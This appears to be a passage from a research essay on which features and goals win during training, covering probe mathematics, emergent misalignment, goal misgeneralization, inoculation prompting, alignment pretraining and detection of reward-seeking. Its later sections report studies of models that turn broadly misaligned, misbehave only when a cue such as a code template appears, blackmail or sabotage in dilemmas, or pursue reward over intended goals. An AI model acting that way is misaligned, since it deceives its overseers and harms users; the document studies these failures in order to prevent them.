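The winner is the feature that changes the activations more. If $\delta_L$ has length 3 and $\delta_C$ has length 2, language wins by 2.5. The angle between them doesn't matter, because the terms that contain $\delta_L\cdot\delta_C$ cancel. English code gives the same margin.

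This also explains why a single strength per feature worked well for probes in the tournament of 37 text features. Each feature's strength is half its squared length, and the margin is the difference between two strengths. As in other regularised linear models, the seed has no effect. The derivation is exact for a probe that assigns each passage to the nearest class average, and approximate for the strongly regularised probes in the tournament. The measured activation differences closely matched those probes' strengths, even for odd features such as capital letters and random strings. The probe ranking had a rank correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 across four other models.

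### Why fine-tuning is harder to predict

The same activation differences predicted fine-tuning less well. Their rank correlation with fine-tuning strength was 0.63 when activations were averaged over the whole passage and 0.85 when they were measured only at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. If the values are normally distributed, the activation differences put about 72% and 83% of pairs in the right order, respectively. A predictor based only on word counts predicted the winner correctly about 67% of the time.

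A likely reason for the gap is that averaging over tokens shrinks the signal from brief cues. Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, Spanish shifts the activations by one unit at every token, and an inserted code word shifts them by ten units at a single token. The average shift is 1 for Spanish and 0.05 for the code word, so its squared length is 400 times smaller for the code word. But the model's attention heads can copy information from that one token to the end of the prompt, where fine-tuning can use it. The tournament's researchers suspected something similar but could not identify the cause.

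A feature's measured strength also depends on the layer. Language was strong in the early and late layers but fell sharply in the middle ones, where argumentative structure was strongest. A researcher who measures only one layer could therefore rank these features in the wrong order.

### When the same features produce a different winner

Each feature has only one strength on the tournament's scale, so reversing which values appear together should not change the winner. But a model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, and when confident was paired with sad and hedged with happy, it learned confidence. Reversing the pairing also changed the winner between sycophancy and hedging, and between argumentative structure and an inserted string.

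The probe derivation predicts no such change, because reversing the pairing replaces $\delta_C$ with $-\delta_C$, which has the same length. Almost all the reversals occurred in fine-tuned models rather than probes, so fine-tuning must do more than fit a linear probe to the average activations. Reversals were more common when the two features had similar activation directions, but many such pairs did not reverse. The seed may also have caused some of the changes in close contests.

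Contests with more than two features are harder to predict. Probes and fine-tuned models agreed less in contests among six features than in contests between two, and the size of the drop depended on the layer.

Even for a linear probe, the rankings from pairs are not enough once there are three features. Suppose A, B and C all agree in training, and on a test case A points one way while B and C point the other. By the same calculation as before, A's margin is

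$$\tfrac12\left(\|\delta_A\|^2-\|\delta_B\|^2-\|\delta_C\|^2-2\,\delta_B\cdot\delta_C\right).$$

The overlap between B and C no longer cancels. If A has length 3 and the others have length 2, A wins by 0.5 when B and C are perpendicular, but loses by 0.5 when they overlap enough that $\delta_B\cdot\delta_C=1$. A beats each rival separately in both cases, so pairwise rankings can't predict the outcome.

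### What the derivations leave out

Most exact results about feature learning cover small networks and simple training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), for example, describes training as alternating between a slow search for a new feature and a rapid drop in loss as the network learns it. The theory applies to two-layer networks with small initial weights and infinitely small steps. Its convergence proof covers an even simpler linear model as the initial weights approach zero.

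Developers usually train large networks with the optimiser Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. In an extreme version of Adam, every weight takes steps of equal size. The three-layer race with starting weights of 0.011 and 0.010 then ends in a split of about 50.1 to 49.9 instead of 99.9 to 0.1, because both weights grow at the same speed. If the weights start equal and one feature has a 10% stronger signal, that feature gets only about 52%.

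Adam does not always produce such an even split. Hermann and Lampinen's networks, trained with Adam, represented one feature much more strongly than the other. The features in those networks shared weights, unlike those in the race. Lampinen and colleagues also found that the architecture, optimiser and task can interact to weaken or reverse the usual preference for simple features.

Most large networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. Doubling all the weights just before such a layer leaves its output unchanged, so larger weights no longer mean that a feature is further ahead. Pretraining breaks another assumption, because the starting weights are no longer small or random.

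### Predicting emergent misalignment

Several studies from 2026 use a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model behave badly on other subjects. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice may start giving dangerous advice about sports. We can think of this as a contest between a narrow rule, "give bad medical advice", and a broad one, "give bad advice". Both rules fit the training data, but they conflict on questions about other subjects.

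In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) predicted which prompts would get the most harmful answers from a fine-tuned model by measuring how far each of 822 prompts was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure is somewhat inflated because they reported the best layer in each case, although many other layers showed the same pattern.

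Distance stopped predicting how harmful the answer would be when Li and colleagues paraphrased a question or added random tokens to the end. These changes could strongly affect harmfulness, but the correlations between their effects and distance ranged from −0.23 to 0.07. A direction fitted to the activations did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. However, fitting it required harmfulness scores from the fine-tuned model, so it cannot be used to forecast harmfulness before any training.

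The same limitation applies to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026). They used activations from before fine-tuning to explain 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions, but only after fitting their predictor to scores from the fine-tuned model. They also tested whether different learning-rate schedules could lead training to a less harmful solution. On their largest question sets, the biggest improvement without a higher training loss was about 1.5 to 4 points out of 100. This suggests that the broad rule had a decisive advantage in that setting, but the test used one model and one dataset, and they did not estimate the probability that the broad rule wins across seeds.

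In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the behaviour itself. They averaged the activations produced by the training data, added this average to the original model's activations, and asked the model questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" The training data looked unrelated to the preferences it produced. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B gave each answer.

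| Answer | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast predicted the right direction in three cases but greatly underestimated the change for Reagan, and it predicted the wrong direction for New York. Wang and colleagues also chose the strength of the added activations that gave the best result, so someone who did not already know the answer might do worse.

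Forecasts across many behaviours have been only moderately accurate. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models to follow one of 49 values at a time and measured the effect on 66 values. The similarity between two values' activations had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the effect that training on one had on the other, compared with 0.05 for the similarity between their written descriptions. No symmetric measure of similarity could have exceeded about 0.89, because training on one value may affect a second more than training on the second affects the first.

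Seeing the trained model makes it easier to predict how far a behaviour will spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) used the share of unsafe or sycophantic answers on the training subject to predict the share on other subjects. After a transformation based on the normal curve, the two shares fell close to a straight line that was similar for different models. For a model left out of the fit, the line typically explained 67% of the variation in unsafe answers and 94% in sycophantic ones. But the slope changed with the layers trained. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to home repairs, training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, and training only the last three gave 0.37. A forecast from the original model's activations alone cannot account for the choice of layers.

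Whether a model becomes broadly misaligned at all is a separate question. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only 2 of 12 open models showed consistent emergent misalignment, and that stopping training early usually avoided it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that small changes in the training data had large effects, and that shifts in the model's activations did not reliably show when misalignment would begin.

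### How good are the predictions?

Researchers can predict the winner fairly well when two text features differ greatly in strength. The tournament's most accurate method for fine-tuned models used results from other contests. Predictions from activations alone are less accurate. Neither method is reliable in a near-tie, where the seed or the pairing can change the result.

None of these studies predicts the share of seeds on which a feature will win. The closest evidence from a transformer comes from Yang and Park, who tried to identify which of their 278 pretrained models would generalise well after fine-tuning, as 15 did. The tenth ranked highest by a linear probe of the pretrained models included 7 of the 15, so choosing from that group raised the chance of picking a good model from about 1 in 19 to 1 in 4. The tenth with the lowest pretraining loss included 2. Ding and colleagues had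 more success in their small modular-addition network, where starting strengths and early growth predicted which frequencies survived.

Extractability can indicate which pairs of features will need more counterexamples. By the same normal approximation as before, it would order about 81% of pairs correctly for BERT and 67% for GPT-2. It does not directly give the share of counterexamples needed, and Lovering and colleagues trained only three seeds per condition, too few to locate the share that gives a 95% win probability. To estimate this threshold for another pair, a researcher would have to measure it for several pairs with the same model and training procedure, then interpolate.

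## How can alignment training give the intended goal a reliable margin?

Developers use alignment training to make a model pursue the goal they intend, but the model may adopt a proxy goal that matches the intended one in training and differs elsewhere. The two goals compete much as language and code did. A developer who trains a single large model gets one seed, so the intended goal needs to win on nearly every seed, not just on average.

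As with feature preferences, an average across models may not show how often training produces the wrong goal. An average misbehaviour rate of 3% could mean that every model misbehaves occasionally, or that three models in a hundred always misbehave and the rest never do.

In the noisy pitchfork, the intended goal's probability of winning depends on its margin, measured in units of the spread between seeds. A margin of 1.645 gives a 95% probability, and 99.9% requires a margin of 3.09. Training can widen the margin by raising the starting preference $m$ or the push $h$. Reducing the spread also helps if the intended goal is already ahead, but if the proxy is ahead, it makes the proxy win more often.

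### Coins and cheese

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. They still played well, but they had learned to move right rather than seek the coin.

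The researchers then placed the coin at a random position in some training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made agents pursue the coin much more reliably, and doing it in more levels helped further.

The proxy was harder to remove in a second game. Agents trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When Langosco and colleagues instead trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

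A likely reason for the difference is how much reward the agent loses when the proxy fails. An agent that runs past a coin can lose the whole reward for that level, while one that heads for the corner when the cheese is a few squares away loses only a little time. Training pushes more strongly towards the intended goal when the two goals conflict more often and when the agent loses more by following the proxy in those conflicts.

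Langosco and colleagues report that the agents behaved consistently across several seeds. The agents therefore learned the proxies repeatedly, but we can't tell from this on what share of seeds an agent would pursue the coin instead if it were placed randomly in 2% of training levels.

### When a proxy is good enough for training

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when ordinary training can leave a proxy in place. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels on which pursuing the proxy can reduce reward, and scale the rewards so that an agent's total on any level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$.

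Training rarely finds the best possible agent. If it stops once the average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, then whenever

$$\alpha\le\varepsilon,$$

an agent that pursues the proxy can count as fully trained. For example, if the goals conflict on 1% of levels and training comes within 2% of the maximum, the reward alone does not rule out the proxy. The theorem shows only that the proxy is possible. Which goal the agent adopts then depends on influences the theorem leaves out, such as availability and the seed.

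Minimax-regret training removes this loophole. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. A second program searches for the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those instead of on levels drawn from a fixed mixture. If the agent ignores the cheese, the program can keep choosing mazes where the cheese is far from the corner.

The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every level and therefore has zero regret. If training brings the agent's worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of zero, its regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on every mixture of levels, including the one it meets after training. This bound holds no matter how rare the conflicting levels were at the start.

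Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both methods in three maze games where conflicting levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of the original mixture. The table shows roughly how many of these levels ordinary training needed before agents pursued the intended goal.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the corner | 10% |
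| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |

In the first game, every regret-based method succeeded when conflicting levels made up 1% of the training mixture, and some succeeded at lower shares. The most advanced method could edit existing levels and used the exact maximum reward for each one. Agents trained with it pursued the intended goal in all three games at every nonzero share tested. When edits could also create new conflicting levels, regret-based training could succeed even if the original mixture contained none.

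A regret-based method normally has to estimate the maximum reward, and that estimate can be wrong. In the keys-and-chests game, agents trained on levels with many chests and few keys, and the conflict appeared on levels with many keys and few chests. Agents rarely achieved a high reward on those levels by chance. A method that used the highest reward so far as its estimate therefore underestimated the regret there, and those were the levels it needed. The level-editing method with this estimate did worse than ordinary training in this game.

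The results are averages over several seeds (eight for the cheese-in-the-corner game), so the thresholds show when average performance recovers. Even above a threshold, networks trained from a few seeds could still adopt the proxy.

### Adding examples that separate two features

The tournament of 37 text features included similar tests on language models, which added counterexamples to try to make a weaker feature win. In each counterexample, the two features conflicted and the label followed the weaker one. If code is the intended feature in the Spanish-code example, the counterexamples are Spanish prose labelled as prose and English code labelled as code. For both fine-tuned models and probes, the result depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their share of the training set.

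The cross-entropy loss suggests why. Suppose a model relies only on language, which contributes log-odds of $m$, and trains on $N$ ordinary examples and $n$ counterexamples. Its remaining errors total $N/(1+e^m)$ on the ordinary examples and $ne^m/(1+e^m)$ on the counterexamples. The model's reliance on language stops growing when these totals are equal, at $e^m=N/n$. Both kinds of example still favour code, and together they push towards it by

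$$\frac{2nN}{N+n}$$

in each pass through the data. With 10 counterexamples, this is 19.8 for 1,000 ordinary examples and 19.98 for 10,000. Extra ordinary examples make hardly any difference, because the model already classifies them correctly with high confidence.

A threshold stated as a percentage may therefore not apply to a larger training set. In the maze games, every run of a given game lasted the same number of steps, so a higher percentage of conflicting levels also meant a larger number of them. But the number probably isn't all that matters in these games, since much longer training made ordinary agents only slightly more robust in the cheese-on-a-dish game.

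The tournament also included runs that added a whole class of conflict cases to the training data. In the Spanish-code example, this would mean training on Spanish code, English prose and Spanish prose, then testing on English code. Across 663 pairs of features, adding the third combination moved nearly every result towards the intended feature by 10 to 20 nats, the unit for log-odds with natural logarithms. The model followed the intended feature on the fourth, unseen combination in 69% of cases.

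The other cases show that ruling out a proxy on its own does not rule out every rule that uses it. Suppose positive scores mean code, Spanish and code each add 3 nats, English and prose each subtract 3, and the model has a constant preference of 2 nats for the prose label. Spanish code then scores $3+3-2=4$, English prose $-3-3-2=-8$, and Spanish prose $3-3-2=-2$, so the model labels all three correctly. But it has learned to answer "code" only for Spanish code, so it labels English code, which scores $-3+3-2=-2$, as prose.

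The third cell failed systematically when the original gap between the features exceeded about 12.7 nats (odds of about 330,000 to 1). Most failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying. The third cell also had very little effect when the competing feature changed the whole text, as leetspeak does.

### Naming the goal, or naming the proxy

A developer can also name the intended feature in the training prompt. In the tournament, for instance, a model being taught to detect numbers was told to classify each passage by how many specific figures it used and to ignore everything else. Naming a feature moved fine-tuned models towards it in the large majority of 1,326 tests, including most of those where that feature had been losing. In a model with 27 billion parameters, naming the feature worked even when lying was the intended feature.

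Naming a feature in the instruction probably works by changing the model's starting preference, since the model can already follow instructions and the named feature affects its answers before fine-tuning begins. Probe results hardly changed, because the instruction changed the model's answer but not its internal representation of the passage. Some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, did worse when named. The results for naming and for the third cell are counts of feature pairs, so they don't show how often either method would succeed for a given pair across seeds.

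In inoculation prompting, researchers instead name the unwanted feature in the training prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but often still used capitals.

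This deliberately uses gradient starvation. Suppose that without the instruction, the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.1%. The error factor is then 0.999, and training can reduce it by making the model speak Spanish everywhere. If the instruction raises the probability to 95%, the error factor falls to 0.05, which leaves little error for training to reduce by changing the model's general behaviour.

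This works only if the instruction evokes the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues taught another model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked about as well as naming the language. The same method had a weaker effect with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals. A concurrent paper by Wichers and colleagues, also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that a prompt's effect on the untrained model predicted its effect during training. In one test with playful, brief example answers, inoculation preserved almost all of the playfulness while removing nearly all of the brevity.

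Tan and colleagues also used inoculation against emergent misalignment, for example in models trained to write insecure code. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misbehaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports a drop from about 20% to 3% in one small model.

### A proxy that returns with a cue

A model that rarely misbehaves on a standard test can still have learned a proxy that affects its behaviour only under certain conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, the models gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when the prompt asked for answers in a code-like template, models trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers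 22.3% of the time. These rates are averages over three seeds.

The helpful conversations contradict the rule "always misbehave", but not the rule "misbehave when the prompt looks like code". The model can fit all the data with that combined rule, just as a classifier can fit three cells and fail on the fourth.

Inoculation has the same weakness, and Dubiński and colleagues ran enough seeds to see how much the outcome varies. Their dataset mixed 90 answers that matched details of Adolf Hitler's life with about 3,000 ordinary examples. After training on it, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the dataset's distinctive format. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that instruction, nine of the ten almost never claimed to be Hitler.

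Nine successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate as low as 61%. The researchers excluded the failed model and tested the other nine models with different prompts. With the original instruction, the models claimed to be Hitler nearly 100% of the time. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never did, while others did in up to 90% of answers. The same training procedure therefore produced a fairly reliable result with the first prompt but left the competing behaviors nearly tied with the second.

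The wording of the inoculation also mattered. A different instruction suppressed the behaviour on every seed, and the behaviour returned only with prompts very close to that instruction. Dubiński and colleagues treat the two results as examples of what can happen, not as a general pattern.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports similar sensitivity after moving inoculation to midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The training text used an invented word to mark a quarantined environment. Replacing the word with English synonyms, or telling the model that it was not in such an environment, often brought the misbehaviour back. The strength of the effect varied widely between seeds.

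### Changing where fine-tuning starts

Every fine-tuning run starts from the preference the model learned in pretraining, so better pretraining data could raise the margin for all of them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the descriptions of AI in the training text. They then gave the models situations in which an AI could choose between an aligned and a misaligned action.

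Models trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI reduced this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, about 1% of the training data, reduced it to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the added text reduced the rate from 40% to 6%.

The benefit persisted after alignment training. When the model was prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates were 34% after ordinary pretraining and 9% after pretraining with the added documents. Adding the documents only during the last tenth of the base model's training gave most of the benefit.

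Before alignment training, a model trained on documents about AI systems behaving badly made misaligned choices 51% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on ordinary text. After alignment training, it did better than the ordinary-text model. A simple shift in the starting preference does not explain this reversal. Tice and colleagues suggest that a behaviour may be easier to suppress in later training when the model has already learned it clearly.

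The error bars show variation across eight versions of the prompt, not across seeds. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 graphics processor, so the 59 runs needed to support a 95% win probability would take almost 1.2 million hours.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

A demonstration of good behaviour often fits several rules. If a model refuses to blackmail someone in a story, it may have learned to act ethically or only to refuse in that kind of story. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to avoid blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes in fictional dilemmas.

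| Training data | Amount of text | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals that also discuss ethics | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More refusals that discuss ethics | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The refusals with and without ethical discussion showed the same actions, so most of the difference came from the explanations. One plausible reason is that a rule such as "refuse in this kind of story" predicts the refusal but not the argument for it. A model that had learned only this rule would still make errors in predicting the argument, and it could reduce them only by learning something about ethics. This is an interpretation, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work.

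Training on the advice data worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. The advice data looked quite different from the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to match its written principles, the misalignment rate rose to 19%.

Training on advice also produced the best overall score on a broader test of misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, had trained on dilemmas like those in the test. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models did.

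Kutasov and colleagues report one rate for each dataset, so we can't tell how much these rates vary with the seed. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit its reward if other parts of training encourage this.

### Why two seeds are too few

Most of these studies measured a rate of misbehaviour for one model, or an average over a few. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* shows how much the result can change with a second seed. The study fine-tuned each of its 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds and compared the results with those from fine-tuning on secure code. The two models it counted as consistent showed emergent misalignment on both seeds, and three more showed it on only one.

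Two results out of two are weak evidence of consistency. By the method used earlier, they are compatible with a true rate as low as 22%, and zero out of two is compatible with a rate as high as 78%. The two consistent models had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, so size may have increased the advantage of the broad, harmful rule. But two seeds per model are too few to tell whether that advantage was decisive.

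The seed also affected when a developer would have needed to intervene. In runs of about 40 steps, the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared in Qwen3-235B was step 24 on one seed and step 12 on the other. By then the model had learned 97% of the intended task in the first run and 75% in the second. A developer who chose a stopping point from the first run would have stopped the second too late.

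Stopping at the last safe checkpoint preserved 93% of task performance on average. When the researchers could not save checkpoints, as with GPT-4o, they reduced the learning rate to 3% of its default. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98% of task performance. Testing each run as it trains is therefore more reliable than assuming a setting that worked on one seed will work on the next.

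### When every available case fits the proxy

The main objection to relying on counterexamples is that developers may not have any. If a proxy agrees with the intended goal on every case they can construct, no amount of data from those cases will separate the two. Developers may also misidentify the proxy. In CoinRun, the part of the agent that estimated future reward gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level. But when Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through that wall, it kept moving right in all 114 attempts. A developer who designed counterexamples around the wall would have targeted the wrong proxy.

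Minimax-regret training partly answers this objection, because it searches for levels where the agent does badly, and developers don't need to know why it does. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train on the conflicting levels once they find them, and that the reward is correct there. A reward function that is wrong in rare cases would teach the wrong goal in the cases that matter. If no accessible level separates the goals, the method can't find one to train on.

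Developers can name the goal, use alignment documents or provide written reasons without knowing the proxy. They need only a good description of what the model should do. Inoculation requires some idea of the unwanted behaviour, though the description can be vague. Tan and colleagues prevented a model from learning a hidden trigger by mentioning "an unusual token" without identifying it.

Broad training in good behaviour may also help against proxies that nobody has identified. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. Across 53 separate evaluations, the resulting model scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher than a baseline with the same amount of training.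 It did better on 44 of them, and the improvement was statistically significant on 30. It did significantly worse on three.

In a stricter test, the replacement conversations were only about health, yet the model improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including measures of deception and cheating on programming tasks. Each experiment compared one trained model with one baseline, so the significance tests account for variation in the evaluations but not between training seeds.

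These results don't solve the problem of one especially difficult proxy, the goal of doing whatever earns reward. A model with this goal is called a reward-seeker. Counterexamples can't expose it during training because they reward the intended behaviour, which a reward-seeker will also produce. An honest model and a reward-seeker can therefore look identical as long as the grader rewards honesty.

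*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to create a conflict case by changing what the model believes about the grader. The researchers trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader preferred one way of writing a Python loop and the company's leadership preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then measured how much more often a copy used a given style when it was trained to believe that the grader, rather than leadership, preferred it. They call this difference the grader gap.

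A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap near zero. To check the test, the researchers used a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research trained to exploit its reward. Its average gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model trained in the same way changed much less, which matched Redwood's judgement that it had learned this behavior less strongly.

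Højmark and colleagues then tested checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities stayed close to zero. On two honesty tests, the late checkpoint's behaviour depended much more than the early checkpoint's on what it believed the grader wanted. All of these checkpoints came from one run, so another seed might produce a different trend. The test also detects reward-seeking without correcting it, and training against what it finds could change the model's belief about what earns reward but leave its goal unchanged.

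Developers can get a warning with less work, and without guessing the proxy, by comparing models trained in the same way from different seeds. If the models give different answers on an unfamiliar case, the training data probably did not determine the goal there, and developers can examine the case and decide what the answer should be. For example, McCoy and colleagues' hundred BERT models gave similar answers on ordinary sentence pairs but differed widely where a shortcut failed. This comparison won't reveal a proxy with a decisive advantage, however, because every model will adopt it and give the same wrong answer.
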